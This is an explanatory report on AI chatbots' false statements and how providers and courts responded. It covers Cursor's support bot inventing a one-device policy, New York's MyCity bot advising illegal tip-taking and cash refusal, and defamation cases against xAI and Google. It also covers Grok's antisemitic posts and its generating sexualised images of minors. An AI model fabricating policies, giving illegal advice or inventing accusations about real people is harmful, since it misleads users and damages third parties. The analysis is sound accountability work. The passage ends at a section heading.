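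Since 15 July 2026, China has also had rules for AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and manner of speaking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five government bodies issued them in April. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that involve no such interaction. They would not have covered the app Liang used, and they don't cover most shop chatbots.

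For companion characters, the duty to warn is much more specific than the one in Liang's case. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must repeat this in pop-up messages and show reminders of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. A provider that refuses to fix a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health.

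The rules affected some products before taking effect. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would withdraw their custom agents on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). Many of these agents were characters users had made and published. Doubao attributed the change to a product adjustment, but Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, linked the withdrawals to the agents' long-term memory and assigned roles, which can make users feel they are dealing with a real person.

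Providers must also set up a complaints system with clear procedures and deadlines for replying, and must restrict or suspend a service that poses a major safety risk. But Latham & Watkins' article-by-article summary lists no general duty to correct a false statement or to tell the people who received it that it was wrong. Liang got an admission from the app, but only in his own conversation, so someone else asking about the same university the next day might have got the same wrong answer.

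Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, proposes a better remedy when an AI violates someone's personality rights, for example by damaging their reputation. The provider could send a clarification to the users who saw the offending content, or publish one on a dedicated page. Xu would not have courts also order an apology.

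## How Cursor and New York City handled their chatbots' errors

The software company Anysphere disowned its chatbot's false statement to the public within a week. After New York City's chatbot also misinformed the public, the city government added stronger warnings and kept it online for nearly two years.

### Sam and the one-device rule

Anysphere makes Cursor, a program that helps people write code. In April 2025, Cursor kept logging out customers who moved between computers. One of them asked customer support about it and got an email from "Sam", who called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*. eWeek reported that the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI agent and had made up the policy. Several customers heard about the policy this way, according to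 a New York Times report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, and some users cancelled their subscriptions when the story spread.

Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised personally. He wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy", and blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". On Hacker News, he added that the company had fully refunded the customer who complained and now clearly labelled AI replies to support emails. He attributed that customer's logouts to a timing fault that created unneeded login sessions, which displaced the real ones, and said the company had released a fix. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Auto logout frequently* similarly found that a single login opened more than ten sessions in some versions.

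That was a quick and fairly full response to one customer. But Truell mentioned no message to the others Sam had misinformed, so they could learn of the error only from his posts or the news coverage.

Truell's denial also left the real rule unclear. Cursor did restrict the use of one account on several machines, though not in the way Sam claimed. During the logout trouble, a reply in the same forum thread told customers not to use several devices at the same time. In *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, one answer put the maximum at three devices and warned that using them at once might get an account flagged for abuse. An answer in *Can I use one Pro account across multiple computers?* said there were "no restrictions". These replies read as though staff wrote them, but most surviving copies are unsigned. When one customer asked for the limit in plain English, they were told it probably wasn't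 "explicitly written anywhere". Sam's answer was still false, since owning two computers broke no rule, but a support bot with no written policy to consult is likely to invent one.

Cursor does seem to have added the labels. In *How to get a human reply*, a customer complains of hearing only from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant". Sam also stayed in service, and customers now knew it was a bot. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, Matt_Lovett calls it the "AI Bot, Sam" and says it promised to connect him with a human, after which he heard nothing. Another customer in that thread says Sam refunded him too early. People who are satisfied with support rarely post about it, so these complaints don't show how common the problem was. They suggest that a label is of limited use to a customer who still can't reach anyone able to overrule the bot.

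### New York's permanent beta test

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. On a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up Air Canada's chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, as quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

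On 29 March The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published its tests of the bot jointly with the local newsroom THE CITY. The bot had said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. It had also said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

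The city left the bot up, as Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press a few days later in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses*. Mayor Eric Adams said he had passed the whole story to his staff to fix. Meanwhile, the city changed the warning on the bot's page. It had previously warned that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Now it called the bot "a beta product", told visitors to double-check its answers, and warned them not to use those answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and the bot answered yes.

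Over time the city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city also made visitors accept the bot's limitations before using it. But in March 2025 it expanded the bot to cover city services generally.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) shows that the bot often refused reasonable questions. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the bot said that it had no information because it knew only about city government topics. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. In the technology office's own review, the bot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. The audit gives no example of the bot still recommending something illegal, so the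 worst errors may have stopped by then.

The technology office claimed an accuracy above 95%. The auditors said it had chosen a favourable way of counting and put the figure for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. Even 95% isn't reassuring for legal information, because people asked the bot more than 2,200 questions that July and August, and a 5% error rate would mean about 110 bad answers. Only 70 people rated the answers, 50 of them negatively, though dissatisfied users may have been more likely to leave a rating. Officials told the auditors they had no plans to take the bot out of beta testing.

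Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and cited its cost, around half a million dollars, as an example of wasteful spending. The bot was gone by 4 February, some 22 months after the city had strengthened the warning. A notice on its page said that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. A restaurant owner who had been keeping part of the staff's tips on the bot's advice would not have learned from the notice that the advice was wrong.

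A 2025 New York City law requires a new office to assess the algorithms that city agencies use and to set up a process for complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026, but in July there was still no sign of it, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), although the budget had money for six staff.

### Five ways to change the answer

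Suppose a shop's bot tells customers they have 60 days to return goods, when the limit is 30. The best fix depends on where the wrong number came from.

If the error came from an old policy page, the most dependable repair is for staff to correct the page. That takes minutes, but the bot will keep using the old text until its software indexes the new version, which may not happen until that night. The 60-day figure can return if another copy survives in a PDF or if an automatic import overwrites the correction with old data. A bot with memory may also pick up the wrong figure from an earlier conversation.

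Sometimes the right page exists but the bot doesn't find it. Staff can change what the bot looks up by removing outdated files or by having it fetch the return period from a database instead of searching prose. This takes hours or days, because a change that improves one answer can make others worse. It is also less reliable, since the wording of a question affects what the software finds. New York's auditors got nothing useful when they asked about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old", but got a detailed answer when they wrote "for 5 year old kid". They didn't establish the cause, though a search that missed the relevant page would explain it. New documents or new search software can bring the error back, and the model may still misstate a passage it has been given.

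The shop can also state in the system prompt that returns are accepted within 30 days, with no exceptions. This takes minutes and affects new conversations immediately. Models usually follow such instructions, but they do so less reliably when the prompt is very long, a retrieved document contradicts it, or a customer keeps arguing. The error can return if someone tidying the prompt deletes the line because nobody remembers its purpose, or if the company switches models.

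A fourth option is to let the model write without restrictions and check each answer before the customer sees it. A filter for "60 days" takes about an hour to set up and will catch that phrase every time, but it will miss "two months" and block the correct sentence "You do not have 60 days". A second model can recognise paraphrases, but it will make its own mistakes. Either check fails if the same bot also answers on a phone line where nobody installed it. The surest way to block wrong answers is to switch the bot off, as Aesthetify and Who Gives A Crap did while they looked for the cause.

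The remaining option is to change the model itself. Retraining usually takes days or weeks, including tests for new faults, and a shop that rents a model may be unable to do it. Model editing replaces one fact by altering a small part of the model's parameters. The computation can take only seconds or minutes, but it requires access to those parameters.

Editing works much less well than early results suggested. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) found that many earlier tests had fed the model the correct words while it was answering, so a wrong first word couldn't lead to further errors. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, against about 96% in the earlier tests. Performance collapsed when the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row. An edited fact can also revert when someone phrases the question differently, and it disappears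 when the developer replaces the model. Editing is a poor way to correct a return period. It makes more sense for a false belief that the model learned in training and repeats everywhere, but even then the company would need evidence that the edit had held. Google failed to convince a court that a model update had ended the risk of repeating a false statement.

The shop has to test whichever repair it picks more than once, because a bot can answer the same question differently each time. If the bot still says 60 days in one conversation out of ten, five test questions will all get correct answers 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 test questions, or 299 if the error survives in one conversation out of a hundred. Software can ask that many questions with little effort, in varied wording, and should ask them again after every change to the model,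 prompt or documents.

### Finding the people who got the wrong answer

None of these repairs helps a customer who has already read the wrong answer. Suppose the bot gave the 60-day figure to 400 customers over nine days, and 250 of them were logged in.

The shop first needs to know when the error began. If it keeps an edit history of the policy page or the system prompt, that may show the date. Then it can search its saved conversations from those nine days. Searching for "60 days" won't be enough, because the bot may have written "two months" or given the deadline as a date. Someone should also read a sample of all the answers about returns to see which wordings the search missed.

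For the 250 who were logged in, each conversation should carry an account number, which the shop can use to find an email address. Of the other 150, some will have typed an order number or email address into the chat, and others will have bought something during the same visit. If that identifies 60 of them, the shop can write to 310 of the 400 people. It can reach the remaining 90 only through a public notice on the returns page and in the chat window. The notice should stay up for at least 60 days, because the last of them may think they have that long.

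The message should give the dates, the wrong answer and the right one, and say what the shop will do for anyone who relied on the wrong answer. Most readers would not realize that a message saying "We have updated our returns information" concerned them.

The shop can also remedy this error simply by accepting returns for 60 days on everything bought during those nine days. That protects even the 90 customers it can't identify, and nobody has to produce a screenshot. This would not work if the bot had understated the return period. If it had said 14 days, some customers would have kept things they didn't want, and accepting late returns wouldn't help those who never came back. The shop would have to find them and offer them a new chance to return the goods.

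All of this depends on the shop having already decided to keep records. If it deletes conversations after seven days and discovers the error at the end of the ninth, it has already lost the records from the first two days, which cover about 89 customers if they were spread evenly. It loses the records of another 44 with each further day of delay. Keeping conversations for longer increases the risk to privacy, because customers may type personal information into the chat. A reasonable compromise is to keep conversations for as long as a customer could still act on a wrong answer, and to let only a few staff link them to names.

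A chat reply usually has no public page where a correction can be attached, as a newspaper article does. New York could still have posted the false answers about tips, cash and vouchers on the bot's page, with the correct law beside each, and asked trade associations to pass the corrections on. This would have taken an afternoon and required no users' contact details.

### Can a disclaimer take the place of a correction?

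Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's technology office, defended the bot to Engadget (2024), saying that the site clearly marked it as a pilot, disclosed the risks, and encouraged users to check its answers against the links provided. She added that it had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers.

The case for disclaimers has some merit. Unlike a correction, a disclaimer is in place before the first mistake and covers mistakes that nobody has found yet. It lets careful users decide how much checking a question needs. If chatbots had to be error-free before launch, none would launch, and some business owners would get no answer at all. The Hangzhou court counted a company's warnings in its favor, although it expected more direct ones where the stakes were high.

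A general warning applies equally to every answer, so a shopkeeper can't tell from it that the answer about cash is wrong and the one about licences is fine. Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for New York restaurants and bars, praised the city for trying but complained in TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* about having to go back to his lawyers after asking the bot a question. The small firms the bot was meant for often can't afford to have a lawyer check its answers, and a business that can afford it has little need for the bot.

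A disclaimer also doesn't protect people outside the conversation. The waiter who loses tips and the tenant whose voucher a landlord refuses never saw the warning or agreed to the bot's limitations.

Before 29 March 2024, the city could say that it was warning the public about errors it didn't know of. After that date, it knew that the bot had told employers they could take tips and that this was illegal. By then asking visitors to double-check everything, the city left them to discover an error it could have told them about in one sentence.

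## Grok and Google in court over false statements about others

On 6 August 2025, Grok's public account on X answered a user with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, an association that runs political campaigns and had taken no part in the conversation. Grok wrongly said that a "high share" of Campact's money came from federal funds. The reply cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact says it receives no state money, directly or indirectly. It doesn't even have tax-privileged status, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

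Campact took Grok's maker, xAI, to court. On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) issued a preliminary injunction forbidding xAI from repeating the claim. Each breach can cost the company up to €250,000.

### Why xAI answers for what Grok posts

German law treats people who pass on someone else's statement as having made it themselves if a sensible reader, considering all the circumstances, would think they had taken responsibility for its content. Lawyers call this adopting the statement. The Hamburg judges held that xAI ran the account and had "in any event" adopted Grok's statements by presenting them there.

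The words "in any event" leave open whether the post was xAI's own statement or one it adopted. The judges didn't need to choose, because xAI lost either way. Adoption suits cases with two speakers, such as a website and a person who posts on it. Grok isn't a person, so there was no other speaker whose statement xAI could have adopted. The judges could have called the post xAI's own statement from the start, as a Munich court later did with Google's search summaries.

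xAI trained the model, put Grok before the public and ran the account, so the court had no responsibility to divide. But the reason it gave was that xAI operated the account. A broadcaster that posted through a persona built on a rented model would be in much the same position, whatever its contract with the developer.

The judges saw no reason to think that people don't take a chatbot's posts as fact. They noted that Grok had described its statements as fact-based, and concluded that users would give them particular weight. That description is poor evidence that Grok is reliable, but the judges were asking how readers would understand the post, and someone who has seen the description is more likely to believe what comes next. xAI can influence the description through training and the system prompt. Readers would have different expectations of a persona presented as a comedian, although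 a list that cites a news programme would still look like a statement of fact.

The order carries limited weight. The judges decided without a hearing because the post was still online. xAI had the chance to respond but filed nothing. The claim was damaging in its context, so xAI had to show that it was true, and the court treated xAI's silence as a failure to do so. The adoption argument did not face a serious defence. According to the published copy, it is unknown whether the order became final.

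Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains why a German court could hear the case. The judges relied on the particular post, which was in German and addressed German users, and not on Grok's availability in Germany. An operator whose persona replies in each user's language could therefore face lawsuits in many countries.

Reports in March 2026 that a Hamburg court had held chatbot operators liable probably concern this order. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, gives no case number or judgment date. But it describes Grok making a false claim about a German association's government funding, which matches the 2025 order, and no later judgment has surfaced.

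### The publisher that Google called a scam

A regional court in Munich gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026, in a case that Google defended (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries a model writes above Google's ordinary search results. The summaries aren't a persona, because they have no name or character, but most of the court's reasoning would apply to any company that offers the public generated answers.

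The claimants were a publishing house, which has twelve imprints, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, somebody searched for the publishing house's online shop, Verlagshaus24, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete offers after the shop's name. The overview began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Another search six days later produced a similar text that added unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

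Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about other companies. The article never mentions the publishers, who swore that they had no connection with those companies. Google offered no real evidence of a connection.

Google's defence relied on the lenient rule for search engines. A search engine operator can't check every page it links to, so under a 2018 ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice it has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. German lawyers call such an operator an indirect interferer. A direct interferer is responsible for its own statement and can face an injunction even if it wasn't at fault. The Munich court treated Google as a direct interferer, for a reason Vetrugno sums up in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* as "authorship rather than retrieval".

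PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies three grounds in the judgment. One is that the overviews reworded and reorganized the search results. The overviews opened by answering "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings and finished with advice, which no linked page did.

The judges gave most weight to the second, that the overviews made claims found in none of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the companies in the law firm's warning or said that the publishers kept switching between names. Google had produced those claims through a system that only Google could influence.

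The remaining ground is that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for a falsehood that took some work to expose. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. This argument applies easily to personas, because a hallucinated claim has no other author for the victim to sue. But by itself it shows only that somebody should be responsible. The court chose Google on the basis of control, since Google could compare its own text with the pages it had drawn on without contacting anyone.

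The court also rejected the main justification for the lenient rule, that people need search engines to find anything on the internet. It reasoned that links already meet that need and a summary above them is a convenience. Google asserted at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave the court nothing to support this.

The ruling covers more than claims an AI invents. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about poor service and about paid subscriptions the publishers had not fulfilled. The judges replied that anonymous reviews don't prove their claims are true, and that Google had adopted the complaints by writing its own statements from them. A review site generally has to act on such a complaint only after someone notifies it, but a company whose AI states the complaint as fact must prove it true. That is a good reason to have a persona say "some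 reviewers complain that" when reviews are its only evidence.

The judges also gave Google's free-speech argument less weight than they would have given a newspaper's. They classed the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but this opinion rested on false claims, came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. The judges regarded AI search mainly as a business activity.

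### Could readers have checked?

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that people are normally liable for a false statement they make, even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages. Many readers go no further, so a front-page statement that is complete in itself has to be accurate on its own. The overview was also complete in itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. Google kept further information about the source behind a three-dot menu. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

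Air Canada and Aesthetify had each argued that customers could find the truth elsewhere on their websites. That argument is even weaker in defamation, because the person who could check the claim is not the person it hurts. Moffatt had a strong reason to get the refund rule right. But someone who reads that a magazine shop is a scam can buy elsewhere and will probably never learn of the mistake, and the publishers couldn't make strangers follow the links.

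The judgment doesn't settle whether a clear warning inside the text would have helped Google. A sentence such as "this summary may confuse companies with similar names" would at least give readers a reason to look further.

### What happened when the publishers complained

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February 2026, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used to resubmit the complaint. On 10 February, a search still produced a text similar in its main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

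Because the publishers had complained through both routes, the court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint. Many companies would welcome that limit, because nobody can read every answer in advance. The judges refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. On 2 February, Google could have compared the overview with its sources and found that the law firm's article was about someone else.

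Later versions of the overviews said that the publisher was not to be confused with one of the dubious companies. Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition because machine learning had revised the text and the old version no longer appeared.

The judges disagreed for two reasons. Google, like Aesthetify, had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Even by Google's own account, no one could rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. The overviews had already differed between two searches six days apart, so the disappearance of one version was weak evidence that its claims would not return.

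### What the publishers lost, and where the case stands

The court rejected two of the publishers' complaints. The overview had said that they worked with a particular debt-collection company. Many honest businesses use debt collectors, so the court didn't think the statement was damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The publishers therefore had to prove it false, but their sworn statement didn't mention it.

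The publishers also wanted to stop Google from saying that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and engaged in debt collection. The court found no such statement in either overview and said that readers might, at most, draw that conclusion. This is puzzling because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces as a screenshot, ends with a warning to readers who deal with Verlagshaus24 about a "known scam" involving both practices. Perhaps the judges read those words as describing the scam and not the publishers, but they didn't explain. Because of these two defeats, each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs, and Google had to pay the other 80%.

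Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google had told reporters it would appeal. No decision on the appeal has surfaced since. Because the judgment is preliminary, German procedure doesn't allow the case to go on to the Federal Court of Justice. That court is more likely to consider AI-generated statements in the appeal over Aesthetify's chatbot.

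Other German rulings suggest where the limits may lie. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a wrong overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with one that a Berlin court gave four days later, in a case where a perfume company objected to AI texts that named its brands and pointed users to cheaper imitations. The Berlin judges held that Google wasn't using the trademarks for its own advertising, partly because the texts matched the search results and every statement had a link. Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, but both courts looked at whether the text seemed to be a search result or Google's own statement. A persona that speaks in the first person under its own name is unlikely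 to be seen as a list of search results.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

An American claimant must prove more. The false statement must have reached someone else, and whoever was responsible for it must have been at fault. A private person generally needs to prove only carelessness, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. These rules suit a newspaper, where someone wrote the sentence and an editor may have questioned it, but usually nobody at a chatbot company sees a sentence before the user does.

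In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. According to a later opinion by a Delaware judge, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the evidence about how the journalist came to receive the statement didn't support the claim that a reasonable reader could have believed it. OpenAI had also proved that it showed users disclaimers.

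To show fault, Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. That wasn't enough, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

The Munich judges would have given that defence little weight, because an injunction there does not require fault. The two courts disagree less about warnings than they seem to, because OpenAI had evidence of the warnings its user saw, while the overview about the publishers gave no sign that it might be unreliable. Walters is a trial-court decision and does not bind other courts. Under its reasoning, though, a company that knows its model makes things up, but does not know which statements are false, is fairly safe from liability until somebody complains.

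### What changes after a complaint

In December 2023 Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him that day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck says the falsehoods continued, and he sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

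The lawsuit, which he filed that October, lists 22 later statements from Google's AI products. They include invented accusations of rape, an invented criminal conviction and an invented shooting. Google doesn't argue that any of them is true. All 22 date from August to October 2025, well after Google had merged Bard into its newer assistant, Gemini, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says the suit is about Bard. The Bard episode is relevant only as evidence that Google knew it had a problem.

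On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. At this stage in Delaware, a claim goes ahead if success is conceivable, and the judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true. She thought it possible that Starbuck's letters had identified the same falsehoods, that the right people at Google had read them, and that those people had done nothing when they could have acted. Starbuck will eventually have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence and show actual malice in particular individuals, not just in the company as a whole.

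Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the output of Google's AI, which allegedly stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams refused to rule out, before anyone had examined the evidence, that the system could review its own programming and report on it accurately. That decision was about timing, and the allegations will probably be hard to support once engineers testify, because a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence. But Starbuck can now use the lawsuit to demand Google's logs.

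Adams has not decided whether Google's disclaimers protect it. Google asked her to take judicial notice of them, but she didn't know what they said or whether the people who read the statements about Starbuck had seen them. She distinguished *Walters* partly because the court in that case had evidence on both points. A company that wants to rely on its warnings should therefore keep a record of which warning each user saw.

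In a similar suit, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, says Google's overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint the next month, Keene alleged that the false claims had continued into late September, long after he told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The allegations remain unproven.

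Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the strongest evidence of loss. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had seen on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. In fact, no government had ever sued the company. If these customers testify, Wolf River can show who received the statement, that they believed it and what it cost the company, whereas Starbuck so far has two unnamed people and a figure from a chatbot. A local contractor also has a fair chance of counting as a private party, in which case it would not have to prove actual malice.

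The company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge held that it had asked too late, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. Google had known how much was at stake since March 2025, when it received the complaint and a letter that gave the $24.7 million figure. The case therefore belongs in Minnesota's state courts, and no ruling on its merits has surfaced.

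### Section 230 and who provided the words

Section 230 is a 1996 American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It doesn't treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a user libels a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the network.

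Whether this covers generated text depends on who provided it. If an AI summary repeats a forum post word for word, calling a plumber a thief, and links to the post, the company has a good argument that the forum user provided the accusation. The argument is much weaker if the model confuses two people with the same name and the summary wrongly states that the plumber went to prison, because no other person made that statement. An accurate paraphrase of the forum post falls in between.

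In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Theirs is the better reading for invented claims, because a company that develops and runs a model is at least partly responsible for creating what it writes. The model chooses the words, and in the disputed cases it also supplies the false fact. The argument for protection is that a model works from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt. Search engines also select and shorten other people's text, and courts have long protected them. A user who asks a chatbot to invent a crime for a named neighbour has also contributed a good deal to the result.

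The Starbuck ruling doesn't test this. Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show damages, publication and actual malice, and didn't rely on Section 230. It also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects companies that store other people's content. The Munich court refused to apply that protection because the overview was Google's own content. An American judge who treated an invented claim as the company's own content would have little reason to apply Section 230, though the claimant would still have to prove fault.

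### What a defamed person can obtain

German courts can stop a false statement fairly quickly. Campact got its order 48 days after Grok's post, and the publishers got theirs 115 days after they first complained. Neither had to prove that the company was careless or that the false statements had driven away donors or customers. American law offers a greater prospect of money, but the case is longer and riskier.

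| Remedy | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Follows from a ban, because leaving the statement up would breach it | A court may order it after finding the statement false, but rarely before |
| Ban on repetition | Available early, without proof of fault or loss, and backed by fines | Rare before judgment, because of the constitutional protection of speech |
| Damages | Require fault and a separate claim | The main remedy, if the claimant proves fault |
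| Published correction | A claimant can seek retraction of a false factual statement | Courts generally can't order one, but a settlement can include one |

Campact and the publishers asked only for a ban on repeating the false statements, so these cases don't show how a German court would assess damages for a chatbot's falsehood or word a retraction.

A ban is also harder to obey when a model writes the text. xAI can take down one post, but Grok may repeat the claim in another post or in a private conversation. Both German orders refer to the statements as they appeared in particular texts, so the parties may dispute whether a paraphrase breaches them. The victim also has to find the paraphrase, which is easy enough on a public account but nearly impossible in other people's private chats.

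American companies have some reason to correct errors before any judgment. Adams noted that a refusal to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice, so a prompt correction removes one piece of evidence against the company. Settlements can also include terms that a court wouldn't order. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and he went on to advise Meta on bias in AI.

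None of these rulings required a company to tell people who had already read the false claim that it was wrong. Google's revised overview came closest to a correction, since it said that the publisher was not the dubious company it had been confused with. But it reached only people who searched later, and anyone who had read the January version and taken their business elsewhere had no reason to search again. The revised overview also still put the two companies' names side by side.

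## Grok's apologies and who was speaking

A Hamburg court held xAI answerable for posts by Grok's public account on X. That account has posted two widely reported apologies. xAI wrote the first in July 2025, and Grok generated the second at the end of that year because a user told it to.

### An apology from the company

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler and insulting stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames. That night a notice on its account began "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok" and promised to remove them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. A full apology followed late on Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes to the xAI team.

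NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI's apology at length. The company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, saying the update had run for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* explains that an outdated instruction in the system prompt had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts around it. xAI said the language model itself was not the cause. The company said it had removed the old code and reworked the system, and it promised to publish the new system prompt.

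This was a fairly good apology. Readers learned what had gone wrong and for how long, and outsiders could check whether the company published the prompt. But xAI described the software fault without explaining the decisions that had let it through. It called the code "deprecated" (out of date), which makes the episode sound like an accident. NPR linked the posts to an instruction that xAI had added only that weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI also called the episode an isolated incident, though in May it had blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt when Grok kept raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

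Grok had meanwhile defended its posts, answering critics with lines such as "truth ain't always comfy" and later describing its use of the name "MechaHitler" as "pure satire". Within a week, the same account had also apologised for the posts. NewsNation credited the apology to Grok in its headline but made clear in the article that xAI had written it.

### An apology on request

At the end of December 2025, Grok was creating sexualised images of real people, including minors, at the request of X users. On 31 December a user asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok wrote a note expressing deep regret, which mentioned "a failure in safeguards" and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". The next day, someone asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology", and it wrote that people who couldn't handle innovation should "log off". Techdirt's *Journalistic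 Malpractice* reproduces both notes and mentions users who wanted the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish *Star Wars* character.

The internet humorist dril asked Grok to take the apology back, and it replied "my apology stands", according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The defiant note shows how easily a different request produced the opposite response, though anyone who saw only the exchange with dril might have taken Grok's reply for conviction.

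Many news outlets reported the first note as an admission. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, collects examples, including a Newsweek headline that Grok had apologised. The Daily Beast went further with a headline that began "Elon Musk's X Admits".

xAI had admitted nothing. When Reuters asked it for comment, it sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and Gizmodo got the same words. On 2 January, Ars Technica checked the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Elon Musk and found no official acknowledgement. The safety team posted its first response the next day. It blamed the users who had requested the images, warned that X could suspend them, and offered no apology, Ars Technica reported on 5 January.

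X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January and later that month barred users from asking Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The New York Times (2026) quotes a company statement from that time, which promises "zero tolerance" for such material but contains no apology.

### Does quoting the bot let the company off?

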